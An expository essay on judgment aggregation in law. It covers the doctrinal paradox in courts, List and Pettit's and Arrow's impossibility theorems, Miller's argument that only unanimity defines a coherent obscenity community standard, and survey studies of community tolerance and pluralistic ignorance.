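Someone who particularly wants to avoid punishing the innocent therefore has a reason to prefer voting on the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager credit Rabinowicz with proving the general result that voting on the conclusion is at least as good as voting on the premises at avoiding false positives, and no better at avoiding false negatives.

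The premise-based procedure also gives people a reason to misreport their judgments. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates this with the contract case. Judge 3 believes there was a breach but no contract, so she thinks the defendant should win. If she votes honestly on both issues, the defendant loses. If she votes that there was no breach, that issue fails by two to one and the defendant wins. She would have no reason to lie if the judges voted directly on liability, because her honest vote would help the defendant.

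### The paradox in real courts

The US Supreme Court decides cases by voting on the outcome. Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, describe how the paradox can arise when the justices disagree about a precedent. The justices should follow a precedent if it is good law and applies to the case before them. The law professor David Cohen found eleven cases before 2010 in which a majority accepted each of these points but the Court did not follow the precedent.

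One of them is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), about whether taxpayers could sue over government spending that they said supported religion. A 1968 precedent, *Flast v. Cohen*, had allowed such a suit over spending authorized by Congress, but the spending in *Hein* came from the executive branch. Four justices thought *Flast* was good law and covered the new case. Three thought it was good law but did not cover executive spending. The other two thought it covered the case but was bad law. A majority of seven to two therefore thought *Flast* was good law, and a majority of six to three thought it covered the case, but the taxpayers lost by five to four.

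Friedman and Weymark add a possible twelfth case, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), which counts only on one reading of Justice Scalia's separate opinion. They also discuss Cohen's suggestion, made before the Court decided the abortion case *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, that the justices might divide in this way over *Roe v. Wade*. The justices did not, because five of them voted in June 2022 to overrule *Roe*, leaving no majority for keeping the precedent.

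Such cases may be more common than the published opinions suggest. A judge who thinks a claim fails on one issue does not have to give her opinion on the others, and she may sometimes have a reason not to. In *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance* (1989), Scalia left one issue open. David Post and Steven Salop, whom Friedman and Weymark cite, argue that the paradox would have been visible if he had stated his likely view of that issue. If he had done so during the justices' private discussions, some of them might have changed the result.

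A similar example comes from France, where the Constitutional Council releases the minutes of its deliberations after 25 years. Using those minutes, Philippe Mongin and Samuel Ferey conjecture that a member named Vedel drafted a 1985 decision about an education law so as to hide a doctrinal paradox.

A judge who leaves an issue open has not lied, unlike Judge 3 when she denies a breach she believes happened. But silence can have much the same effect, because the other judges cannot respond to a view they have not heard.

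### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule that avoids the paradox. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can do so while keeping certain attractive features of majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that must judge at least two separate propositions and a third that combines them, such as "the film is prurient," "the film is offensive" and "the film is both." It says that no aggregation rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

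1. **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete and consistent.
2. **Collective rationality.** The group's opinions are also complete and consistent. The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, and never accepts propositions that cannot all be true.
3. **Systematicity.** The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
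4. **Anonymity.** Everyone's opinions have equal weight.

For three jurors, the table of their votes nearly proves the theorem. Two jurors accept "prurient," two accept "offensive" and two accept "not both." Anonymity means that only the number of jurors on each side matters. Systematicity means that the same number must produce the same answer for every statement, so the group has to accept all three statements or reject all three. Either way, it contradicts itself. If it accepts them, it says that the film is prurient and offensive but not both. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to say that the film is neither prurient nor offensive, and also that it is both.

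The proof never mentions a majority, so it also rules out stranger methods, such as letting the smaller side win. Any rule that handles this case has to give up at least one of the conditions:

| Condition given up | What the group can do instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use majority voting only when opinions line up in a suitable way | Opinions may not line up |
| Collective rationality | Accept only what more than two-thirds of members accept | Some questions get no answer |
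| Systematicity | Vote on premises, or on the conclusion alone | Misreporting, or a decision without reasons |
| Anonymity | Let one person decide | Everyone else's opinion is ignored |

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) explains that opinions line up when the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority's opinions are then the same as those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent because hers are.

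The three jurors cannot form such a row. Juror 1 is the only one who thinks the film is both prurient and offensive, so she would have to stand at one end. Jurors 2 and 3 would then both have to stand next to her, Juror 2 because they agree about prurience and Juror 3 because they agree about offensiveness. This resembles Bret Boyce's objection that no single scale of tolerance fits all residents.

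The two-thirds threshold prevents contradictions because any three groups that each contain more than two-thirds of the members must share at least one member, who would have to accept all three inconsistent propositions. In the contract case, though, two votes out of three are not more than two-thirds, so the court would reach no conclusion about the contract, the breach or liability. The court would need a default for such cases, and the choice of default would determine who wins.

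Systematicity is the easiest of the conditions to give up, because legal doctrine already treats the answers to some questions as reasons for the answers to others. The premise-based procedure violates it by letting votes about the contract and the breach determine liability. The conclusion-based procedure violates it by ignoring the votes on those issues, and also leaves the court without a complete set of opinions. Distance minimization gives up systematicity too, but it doesn't settle the contract case, because the three judges' sets of opinions tie for the smallest total distance.

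Giving up anonymity helps little. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, which shows that the only procedures that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships, so a group cannot avoid the paradox just by giving its more experienced members extra votes.

A theorem by Mongin and Franz Dietrich, presented in Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), shows a further limit of the premise-based procedure. If a group decides each premise separately and must accept anything that all its members accept, and the propositions are connected closely enough, one person has to dictate the group's opinions on the premises. This problem doesn't arise in the contract case if the judges treat the legal rule as fixed. Any two majorities share at least one judge, so the court can never hold the defendant liable when every judge thinks he is not. But with three disputed elements, majority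 voting on premises can override a unanimous verdict, as it does for the film that no juror considers obscene.

### Rankings as sets of judgments

Condorcet's voting cycle turns out to have the same structure as the contract case. Suppose that three residents rank three possible sites for the nightclub. The first ranks Mill Street above Station Road and Station Road above Canal Street. The second ranks them Station Road, Canal Street, Mill Street, and the third ranks them Canal Street, Mill Street, Station Road. Each ranking is equivalent to a set of yes-or-no answers:

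| | Mill above Station? | Station above Canal? | Mill above Canal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Resident 3 | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The answers match those of the three judges exactly. Here, transitivity connects the columns instead of a legal rule. It requires that if Mill Street is above Station Road, and Station Road is above Canal Street, then Mill Street is above Canal Street. The majority's answers violate this requirement.

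Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, use this translation to derive Arrow's theorem from a theorem about judgments. List and Pettit's theorem assumes that the rule treats all questions alike and gives everyone equal weight. Arrow assumed neither, so Dietrich and List prove a stronger theorem with weaker conditions. They show that if the propositions are connected closely enough, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and two further conditions: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to it, and the group accepts whatever everyone accepts.

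They then show that the comparisons among three or more options are connected closely enough. For rankings, the four conditions become four of Arrow's axioms. The condition about separate questions, for example, becomes Arrow's requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow's remaining axiom excludes dictators, so no rule satisfies all five.

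The derivation gives Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties, and a slightly weaker version if people may rank options equally. It does not cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences. Conversely, *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting* (Porello, 2010) derives a theorem about ranking judgments from Arrow's theorem.

These results do not show that preferences are a kind of judgment. The proof depends only on the pattern of yes and no answers, so it would hold even if, as Rabinowicz objects, preferring something is different from judging it better. Mongin, however, considers it plausible that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she judges it preferable.

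The difference matters again when the town has to deal with the cycle. In the contract case, the law determines which questions are premises, but with the three sites, the chair of a meeting could treat any two comparisons as premises and deduce the third. Mill Street would come first if she chose the first two columns of the table, Station Road if she chose the last two, and Canal Street if she chose the first and last.

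If the residents were only saying which site they wanted, none of these results would be better justified than the others, and the town might as well draw lots. But if they were judging which site was safest for people walking home at night, at least two of the three rankings would be wrong, and the town would do better to have someone inspect the streets.

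## Why majority judgment also fails to define a community standard

Majority votes on the three nightclub sites produced a ranking that no consistent person could hold. Majority votes on books and films can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that a tiny community has three members, and that only three works exist, a novel, a film and a song:

| | Novel | Film | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Permit | Condemn | Condemn |
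| Sam | Condemn | Permit | Condemn |
| Tess | Condemn | Condemn | Permit |
| **Majority** | **Condemn** | **Condemn** | **Condemn** |

A majority can condemn every work even if each person in the community would permit some. Requiring a larger majority would not prevent this. If 100 people each permitted a different hundredth of all works, 99 people would condemn each work, so even a rule requiring 99 votes for a ban would ban everything.

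Miller argues that no workable rule can turn residents' judgments into an acceptable community standard. His argument covers all possible rules, as Arrow's does for preferences, but it depends on assumptions that a defender of majority rule could dispute.

### Four conditions on a community standard

Miller assumes the aggregation hypothesis and restricts standards in only one way. Neither a person nor the community may condemn every work, because a legal system committed to free speech could not accept such a standard. A person may permit every work, since nobody has to find anything offensive.

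He also assumes that the court knows everyone's standard. No real court does, but he argues that a juror who could not define the community's standard with perfect information certainly could not define it with less.

One person is at least as tolerant as another if she permits everything that the other permits. Neither Rosa nor Sam is at least as tolerant as the other, since each permits a work that the other condemns. But Rosa becomes more tolerant if she starts to permit the film and still permits the novel.

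Miller proposes four axioms:

1. Homogeneity: if everyone has exactly the same standard, the community has that standard too. Otherwise the court must be getting the community's standard from somewhere else. Miller says that the old *Hicklin* test fails this condition because it relies on the judgments of people who are now dead.
2. Responsiveness: if some people become more tolerant and nobody becomes less so, the community must still permit everything it permitted before. Without this axiom, a bookseller could go to prison because his neighbors had become more tolerant.
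3. Anonymity: if two people trade standards, the community's standard stays the same. The law generally treats people equally, and the U.S. Supreme Court requires jurors to consider the views of all adults.
4. Neutrality: if everyone trades their verdicts on two works, such as *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the community's verdicts on them trade places too. Any difference in how the law treats the two books should come from the residents, because no court or scholar has found an objective way to compare works for obscenity. Counting the explicit passages would be one way, but courts have to judge each work as a whole.

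May's neutrality axiom requires a rule to treat the two sides of a vote alike, while Miller's axiom of the same name requires a rule to treat all works alike. A rule can satisfy Miller's axiom and still make it harder to condemn a work than to permit one.

### Attempts to repair majority rule

An obvious repair is to follow the majority unless it condemns everything, in which case the court condemns only what everyone condemns. Miller calls this the semi-majority rule. In the example, the majority condemns all three works, but the members do not unanimously condemn any of them, so the court permits the novel, the film and the song.

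Suppose that Rosa comes to accept the film as well as the novel. The film now has two supporters, so the majority no longer condemns everything and the court follows the majority again. Two of the three members still condemn the novel and two still condemn the song, so the court bans both. The songwriter now faces conviction because Rosa accepted the film. Nobody became less tolerant, so the rule violates responsiveness.

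Miller considers several other rules that always leave something permitted:

| Rule | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority, but let the president permit any work | Anonymity |
| Follow the majority, but always permit the Bible | Neutrality |
| Condemn what everyone condemns, unless that is less than one percent of all works, in which case condemn nothing | Homogeneity |
| Never condemn anything | Homogeneity |

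The rule about the Bible also violates homogeneity in a town where everyone condemns the Bible. The one-percent rule fails because everyone might condemn the same very small group of works, and the court would then ignore a standard the whole community shared.

### Why only unanimity is left

Under the unanimity rule, the community condemns a work only if every member condemns it. Miller proves that only this rule satisfies all four axioms.

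The unanimity rule satisfies these conditions. If everyone has the same standard, everyone condemns the same works, and so does the community. If people become more tolerant, the list of works that everyone condemns cannot grow. The result does not depend on the names of the people or the works. The community never condemns every work, because each person permits something.

The proof that every other rule fails has two steps. Suppose that the same three people judge six works:

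| | Actual standards | If everyone were more tolerant | If everyone were stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa permits | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Sam permits | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| Tess permits | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

The first step is to show that the community must condemn work 6, which all three people condemn. If each of them came to permit every work that any of them permits, they would share a single standard that condemns work 6, so by homogeneity the community would condemn it too. Responsiveness doesn't allow the community to switch from permitting a work to condemning it as people become more tolerant, so the community must already condemn work 6 under the actual standards.

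Step two shows that the community must permit work 1, even though Sam and Tess condemn it. Suppose all three people became stricter, until each permitted only one work and no two permitted the same one. Works 4, 5 and 6 would then have no supporters, so by step one the community would condemn them. Works 1, 2 and 3 would have one supporter each.

The community must give these three works the same verdict. Suppose everyone swapped their verdicts on works 1 and 2, so that Rosa permitted only work 2 and Sam only work 1. By neutrality, the community's verdicts on the two works would also swap. But the result is the same as if Rosa and Sam had swapped standards, so by anonymity the community's verdicts would not change. Both can be true only if the community gives works 1 and 2 the same verdict. The same reasoning applies to work 3.

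The community cannot condemn all three works, because it would then condemn everything, so it permits all three. If everyone returned to their actual standards, they would become more tolerant, so by responsiveness the community would still permit work 1. The same argument applies to any work with at least one supporter. Majority rule, by contrast, would permit works 2, 3 and 4 but condemn works 1 and 5.

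People who want to avoid Arrow's theorem often reject his requirement that the group rank each pair of options separately. Rejecting it would not help here, because Miller's four axioms include no such requirement. Miller thinks a court might reasonably consider what people say about *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* when it judges *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

Someone who disagreed could drop responsiveness and instead require the verdict on each work to depend only on opinions about that work. Miller shows that this also leads to the unanimity rule. Together with anonymity and neutrality, the new requirement means that only the number of people who condemn a work can matter. If some number short of everyone were enough, and there were at least as many works as people, opinions could divide so that exactly that number condemned each work. The community would then condemn everything.

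The result also holds if the community needs separate standards for prurience and patent offensiveness. The unanimity rule avoids the doctrinal paradox for these two elements, because everyone finds a film both prurient and offensive exactly when everyone finds it prurient and everyone finds it offensive.

### "Similar to" unanimity, or exactly unanimity

Miller's 2013 article says a rule satisfying the axioms must be "similar" to the unanimity rule, while the 2024 article says it must be the unanimity rule. The difference comes from the number of works people permit.

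Step two of the proof leaves each person with a permitted work that nobody else permits. This is always possible if everyone permits at least as many works as there are people, and in the example each of the three people permits exactly three. With two separate standards, everyone must permit twice as many works under each. The 2013 version has a finite set of works, and its theorem covers only cases where everyone meets this minimum.

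When people permit fewer works, other rules can satisfy the axioms. Miller gives an example of a rule that follows unanimity except when everyone permits exactly one work, in which case it permits only the most popular work, or works if there is a tie. Suppose Rosa and Sam permit only the novel and Tess permits only the song. This rule permits only the novel because it has more supporters, whereas the unanimity rule would permit both. The exception never violates responsiveness, because anyone who became more tolerant would permit a second work, and the rule would return to unanimity.

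In a city of 100,000 adults with separate standards for prurience and offensiveness, everyone would have to permit at least 200,000 works under each standard. Miller expects people to meet this minimum easily, because the set includes every work that anyone could create. Someone who permits a cookbook would presumably also permit a version with one comma moved, which counts as a separate work.

Miller (2009), in *Essays on Law and Economics*, turns this observation into a fifth axiom. He notes that someone could probably add a small spot of blue paint to a painting, or to its frame, without changing anybody's verdict. Under this axiom, if each work gains a near copy that everyone judges the same way as the original, the community should give the copy the original's verdict and leave its other verdicts unchanged. Only the unanimity rule satisfies all five axioms, even in the finite model.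 A person who permits one work permits two after one round of copying and four after the next, which is enough for a community of three.

The 2024 article instead uses an infinite set of works and requires each person to permit more than zero percent of it. Everyone then permits infinitely many works, so step two can always give each person a share of their own, and the result is exact. The two versions have the same practical meaning for communities and works like those in obscenity law.

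### Three choices for the law

Miller concludes that the law can do one of three things: adopt the unanimity rule, adopt a rule that violates an axiom, or stop basing the legal standard on residents' judgments.

The unanimity rule would make obscenity convictions nearly impossible. A defendant who lived in the community could defeat the charge by sincerely believing his own film was acceptable. Prosecutors could not easily prove he thought otherwise, because the Fifth Amendment probably protects him from having to reveal his opinion. They might do better against a website owner from another state, but they would still need everyone in the local community to condemn the site.

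Jurors could instead ask whether every *reasonable* resident would condemn the work. Miller reads Devlin as defending a test of this kind. The test would work only if the court could decide who is reasonable without considering how they judge the work. Otherwise the court could make any verdict unanimous by calling everyone who disagreed unreasonable.

Under Miller's second option, a court might give parents' opinions extra weight, which violates anonymity. It could avoid the violation by defining the community as parents only, because the axiom does not specify who belongs to the community. A court that counted four-letter words would violate neutrality. Miller argues that a court would have to accept the defects of whichever rule it chose. He does not claim that such rules are irrational, and he acknowledges that logic and evidence cannot prove his axioms correct.

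Canada has taken the third option by replacing its community standard with a test of harm. Miller sees nothing wrong with this in itself, but says it would be a complete change of approach for the U.S. Supreme Court.

### Communities that agree on almost nothing

The case against majority rule depends on communities in which no work has the support of at least half the members. In real towns, nearly everyone permits cookbooks, bus timetables and most children's stories, so the majority would permit many works even in a very strict town. If a court considered only communities like these, majority rule would satisfy all four axioms.

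The repaired version of majority rule would also cause no trouble there, because it led to an unfair conviction only when the community moved from condemning everything by majority vote to accepting something. A judge could reasonably adopt the rule without worrying about a town where most people object to every cookbook.

Miller's theorem excludes this answer because the theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of standards. This requirement makes sense when nobody knows what opinions people will hold, and mathematicians have good reason to want a definition without gaps. But a court needs a standard for the people who live in its district, and it can be very confident that they agree about cookbooks.

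Miller considers a related objection, that free speech might not require a community to permit any work beyond those the law already protects. Under existing law, a work cannot be obscene if it shows no sexual conduct or has serious value, and courts also protect works too tame for any community to condemn. Plenty of books and films would therefore remain legal even if a majority condemned everything else.

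The first of his two replies is that community standards may cover all works, with the legal protections serving only to check whether jurors have applied those standards properly. But if the standards cover all works, including cookbooks, a majority is practically certain to permit something. If they cover only sexual works without serious value, a majority might well condemn all of them, but that would not be a ban on all expression.

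His other reply is that obscene works must be much worse than average, and that works cannot all be worse than average. The second claim is true of all works taken together, but every work in a smaller group can be worse than the overall average, just as every student in a remedial class can score below the school average.

In his 2009 thesis, Miller says more directly that reasonable people should accept some works that lack serious value. This seems right, since a dull romantic comedy may be worthless and still decent. But if reasonable people mostly accept the same dull comedies, majority rule again permits some works.

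The ban on condemning everything also makes the theorem favor tolerance. Without it, majority rule would satisfy all four axioms in every community. If the ban were instead on permitting everything, the proof would work in reverse, and the only acceptable rule would condemn any work that even one person condemned. A reader who doubts that the ban matters in practice therefore has good reason to doubt that a community must adopt the unanimity rule.

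### If works lie on one scale

Majority judgment also works well if everyone agrees on how to order the works. Suppose films have explicitness scores from 0 to 10, and five residents set limits of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Three residents permit a film that scores 5, but only two permit one that scores 6. The majority's limit is therefore 5, the median of the five limits.

This standard cannot condemn everything, because all five residents permit films that score 2 or less. It also responds properly when people change their minds. If the resident with a limit of 4 raises it to 6, the median rises to 6. If the strictest resident lowers hers from 2 to 0, the median stays at 5, while the mean falls from 5.4 to 5.

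Miller cites the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski, who suggested in 1987 that a community standard is an average or median of this kind. In his thesis, Miller shows that a median can satisfy all four axioms when works lie on one scale. Each person has a lower and an upper limit, and the community's limits are the medians of these. Neutrality has to be weaker here, because swapping two works arbitrarily would destroy the order. It requires only that stretching, squeezing or reversing the whole scale changes the community's standard in the same way.

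The thesis proves that, on a single scale, this median rule is the least permissive rule that satisfies the axioms. The most permissive such rule accepts everything between the lowest and highest limits that anyone sets. The unanimity rule is therefore no longer the only choice.

Lower limits make sense for conduct, though they seem odd for obscenity. Suppose three people think the acceptable speeds on a foggy road are 20 to 30 miles per hour, 35 to 45, and 50 to 60. At least two of the three reject every speed, so a majority vote on each speed would permit none. The middle lower limit is 35 and the middle upper limit is 45, so the median rule permits speeds from 35 to 45.

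Miller does not think obscenity has such a scale, and he relies on Boyce's objection that people can be tolerant of different things. In *Obscenity and Community Standards* (2008), Boyce rejects the community standards test on broader grounds, arguing that it conflicts with freedom of expression and conscience. But according to Miller, Boyce accepts that a community's standard must in some sense combine the standards of its members.

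The objection is strong against taking a median or an average, which requires a scale of tolerance, but weaker against majority rule, which only requires people to vote on each work. A resident who tolerates nudity but not violence and one who tolerates violence but not nudity would both accept films with little of either, as would most of their neighbors. Residents can therefore sort the films by majority vote, one at a time, without deciding which resident is more tolerant.

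### Denying neutrality or the aggregation hypothesis

A court could also reject neutrality on principle. It might say that a film of a real assault differs from a love story in ways that matter whatever residents think, and that the rule should reflect this. Step two of the proof would then fail, because the court would no longer have to treat two works alike just because they had the same number of supporters.

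Miller would reply that nobody has found an acceptable way to make such comparisons, and that any distinction should come from the residents. This reply is fair if the purpose is to learn what the residents think. But a court can treat a few kinds of work differently without ranking all works. Courts can often establish consent and the presence of children without consulting anybody's taste.

Rejecting the aggregation hypothesis would avoid the theorem altogether. Miller defends the hypothesis by arguing that we can observe a community only through its members, so only a theory based on individuals can be scientific. This argument shows that the evidence must come from individuals, but not that their verdicts on works are enough to settle the community's standard. Individuals also provide other evidence, such as their reasons, complaints and behavior.

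Dworkin's test treats two people with the same verdict differently if one has a moral reason and the other is only repeating what a friend said. A court that used it would still study individuals, but it would need to know their reasons as well as their standards. Similarly, Miller notes that a community standard could depend on whether people commonly know that others consider a work obscene. His model leaves out such second-order beliefs unless they affect a person's own verdict.

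These alternatives do not guarantee a good rule. For instance, a court that excluded people without proper reasons would still have to combine the remaining people's opinions, and Miller's theorem would apply.

### From obscenity to the reasonable person

The same problem arises in negligence law if a court defines the reasonable person by what actual people consider reasonable. In Rubinstein's original model, only a dictatorship satisfies several attractive conditions for combining people's views. In an early paper, Miller used a different model to support a "union rule," which counts conduct as reasonable if anyone considers it so. Under this rule, a jury would have to be unanimous to find a defendant liable.

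In *The Reasonable Person*, Miller and Perry (2012) argue much more broadly that only normative definitions of reasonableness are logically acceptable. Normative definitions rest on an ethical commitment, such as maximizing welfare or protecting equal freedom, while positive definitions rest on what people are observed to do or think. Miller and Perry argue that the problems with applying normative definitions are practical and partly solvable, but they do not say which normative definition is best.

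Miller and Perry also extended the argument to other areas of law. *Good Faith Performance* (2013) concludes that every definition of community standards in contract law is either theoretically unsound or impractical. For defamation, they again arrive at the unanimity rule, under which a statement is defamatory only if everyone in the relevant community considers it so. They think this could work if the community were a small group, perhaps the woman's own circle in the Jews for Jesus case. No jurisdiction has adopted this approach, but they prefer it to the English test, which is based on the views of right-thinking members of the general public, and the American test, which is based on those of a substantial and respectable minority.

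The theorem alone does not show that positive definitions are logically unacceptable. The unanimity rule is a positive definition, since it depends on what people actually think, and it satisfies all four axioms. Its fault is that almost nobody would be liable under it. A court can reject it for that reason and choose a rule that violates one of the axioms without contradicting itself, though Miller and Perry may dislike that choice.

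The theorem also applies only to judgments, whereas some positive definitions rely on conduct, such as the speed at which most drivers travel in fog. Miller and Perry need a separate argument against those definitions, and Hand's reason for refusing to let tug owners set their own standard of care would be a good start.

Negligence provides a more realistic case in which majority rule fails. In his thesis, Miller suggests adapting the model by replacing works with actions and giving people a separate standard for each set of circumstances. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver can brake, swerve left or swerve right. Of 100 adults, 40 think only braking is reasonable, 35 think only swerving left is, and 25 think only swerving right is. A majority condemns each action, so under majority rule the driver is negligent whatever she does. A community could easily divide like this, whereas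 a town is unlikely to object to cookbooks.

With only three options, however, a rule less extreme than unanimity can satisfy all four axioms. The court could call an action reasonable if at least a third of the 100 adults, meaning at least 34, accept it. If each adult accepts at least one of the three actions, at least 34 must accept the same one. Under this rule, the driver in the example may brake or swerve left, but may not swerve right. The theorem does not exclude this rule, because nobody can accept 100 different actions when only three exist.

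Miller could answer that there are many more options, because a driver can brake slightly earlier or slightly harder, and these differences are like spots of blue paint. With ten options, the rule would have to allow any action that a tenth of the adults accepted, and with 100 or more it would become the unanimity rule. But this answer again requires the rule to cover a community in which every adult accepts a different way of braking.

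Courts must also combine opinions under a normative definition. If the law defines reasonable care as whatever maximizes welfare, jurors may disagree about what that is, and the court must still turn their opinions into a verdict. But those opinions would then be evidence about what maximizes welfare, and no vote could make the answer right by definition. This is an advantage for Miller and Perry's position, although someone must also decide which normative definition the law should use.

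Other scholars doubt that the law has to choose between the two kinds of definition. Jaeger (2021) adds a group of hybrid theories, and Tobia (2018) defends one in which reasonableness combines what is common with what is good. *The Democratic Standard of Care in Tort Law*, a doctoral dissertation, instead defends a standard that reflects the values of as many as possible of the people locally affected by a kind of act.

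The normative justification for a democratic standard may answer the complaint that common opinion has no moral authority, but a court applying the standard still needs facts about people's values and a way to combine their opinions. For example, if the court permitted only the actions that the largest number of people accepted, an action could lose its protection because people had become more tolerant of a different action.

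Miller is less critical of negligence and contract law in his 2024 article than in his earlier work with Perry. He says community standards may be a fiction in those areas and still be useful, if telling jurors to apply them leads to verdicts that improve welfare. He does not think obscenity law can rely on this defense, because its main justification for punishing someone is that the person violated a community standard. If no coherent standard exists, the state may have no good reason for the punishment.

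## How community standards and reasonableness are measured

Without the complete list of individual standards that Miller's theorem assumes, a court must either guess at the residents' opinions or ask for them, and the answers depend a great deal on the question. Take loud music in a garden after eleven at night. A researcher could put four questions about it to the people on one street:

| Question | What the answer reports | What could show that it is wrong |
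|---|---|---|
| Would you like your neighbors to do this? | A preference | Only the person's own second thoughts |
| Is it acceptable for them to do this? | A permissibility judgment | An argument, if the question has a right answer |
| Do most people here find it acceptable? | A second-order belief | The neighbors' own judgments |
| Do most people here do it? | A belief about common practice | A count of the parties |

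Most residents could sincerely answer no, yes, no and yes. They would dislike the music, think it acceptable to play it on a summer night, believe their neighbors are stricter than they are, and have noticed that everybody plays it anyway. Their belief about the neighbors would be false, and a researcher could prove this by also asking everyone for their own judgment.

Real surveys often use wording that doesn't exactly match any of these questions. A resident asked "Is this tolerated here?" may think about her neighbors' opinions or about whether anyone has ever called the police.

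### Showing residents the films

In *United States v. Pryba*, an obscenity case from the late 1980s, a federal judge excluded a telephone survey because a spoken description did not convey the impact of the images. In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues met this objection by showing people the films. Federal prosecutors had charged a Memphis business, Ellwest Stereo Theaters, over three sexually explicit videos. The business paid for the study and submitted it as evidence, and one of its lawyers, Bradley Shafer, is a co-author.

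The researchers dialed random numbers in the five counties that supplied the jurors. Of the 496 people who finished a telephone interview, 123 came to watch a film, for which they received $30. The researchers randomly assigned 75 of them to one of the charged videos, 25 to an hour of clips from violent "slasher" films, and 23 to an ordinary film. Participants answered questions about a written description beforehand and about the film itself afterwards. In a separate telephone survey, 478 residents answered some of the same questions.

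| | Telephone survey | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexually explicit videos** | | | |
| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and view | 57% | 81% | 77% |
| Tolerated in my community | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| **Violent films** | | | |
| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and view | 53% | 79% | 58% |
| Tolerated in my community | 74% | 83% | 87% |

Answering the question about acceptance is close to judging permissibility, since the question is about what other adults may watch if they want to. Seeing the charged videos changed few people's answers. Linz and colleagues conclude that the law was "wrong" about community disapproval of such material, at least in western Tennessee.

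However, the people who came to watch were more tolerant than their neighbors. Before they saw anything, 81 percent accepted videos of this kind, compared with 57 percent in the telephone survey. Only 25 percent called themselves very religious, compared with 40 percent in the survey. The researchers estimated how the results might have changed if the people who refused to watch any film had taken part. On moderate assumptions, between 55 and 85 percent would have accepted the charged videos. The figure could fall to 40 percent only on an extreme assumption.

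The telephone survey suggests that the real majority was small. When interviewers asked about the depictions of sex themselves, rather than adults' access to the videos, 52 percent found them acceptable. With opinion so closely divided, a verdict could depend on how large a majority each juror thought a standard required.

Acceptance of the slasher films fell by 21 points, to 58 percent, after people watched the clips. Linz and colleagues allow a margin of error of ten points around the 58 percent and say they found no evidence of majority acceptance. With about 25 viewers, the margin is closer to 20 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from just under 40 percent to almost 80. The 21-point drop is better evidence that people had not known what they were accepting.

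Participants who had watched a video charged as obscene also imagined it with scenes of rape and bondage, and then with children. Their average rating of the depictions rose from 3.9 to 5.5 and then to 7.3 on an eight-point scale, where higher numbers mean less acceptable. Their answers about whether the video would appeal to any shameful or unhealthy interest of their own hardly changed. Few people would admit to such an interest, even on a questionnaire they fill in alone, so the answers about prurience probably also reflect embarrassment.

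### The tolerance people attribute to their neighbors

In an earlier study, from 1991, Linz and colleagues showed residents of the county around Charlotte, North Carolina, films from another obscenity case. A much lower percentage thought the community tolerated the films than thought they themselves should be allowed to see them. The researchers called this "prosecution-induced intolerance." For two years the local news had covered obscenity arrests and a trial that ended in guilty verdicts, and residents may have inferred that their neighbors wanted these prosecutions. If so, prosecutors had helped create the opinion that jurors would later attribute to the community.

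This explanation is plausible, but evidence from one county is not enough to confirm it. In Memphis, where prosecutors had also charged the films, the two figures were close, at 77 and 73 percent. For violent films the gap was reversed, with 58 percent accepting them and 87 percent saying that the community did. The researchers had expected this, because video shops displayed slasher films openly and nobody prosecuted the owners.

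The share of people who accept a film can differ from the share who say that most people accept it without anyone being mistaken. If 58 percent of a community accepts a film and everyone is perfectly informed, 100 percent will say that most people accept it. The gap in Charlotte is harder to explain this way, because if most residents really did accept the films, those who said that the community did not were wrong.

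In Memphis, Linz and colleagues also asked respondents what they themselves found *acceptable* but what their community *tolerated*, so the questions differed in both whose view they measured and which standard they used. Someone can tolerate a film without finding it acceptable. The researchers acknowledge this flaw and say that a questionnaire covering every combination would have been too long. They had asked the trial court whether to measure tolerance or acceptance, and whether to ask about the individual or the community, but the court gave no clear answer.

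People also seem to draw on their own opinions when they describe the community's. In a 1990 study of a random sample of adults, a person's own standard was the best predictor of what they took the community's standards to be. This can be reasonable, because someone who knows nothing else about her neighbors can treat herself as a sample of one. But it means that twelve jurors trying to report the community's view may mostly be reporting their own.

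### Pluralistic ignorance

Researchers can detect errors about other people's opinions by asking each person to estimate how many others hold a view, then comparing the estimate with the true number. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) did this in *Misperceived Social Norms*, a study of 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same part of the city. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many men in the room had said yes.

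About 87 percent agreed, and roughly three-quarters of the men guessed too low. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold a different one. It can last a long time because people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, and others take their silence as agreement.

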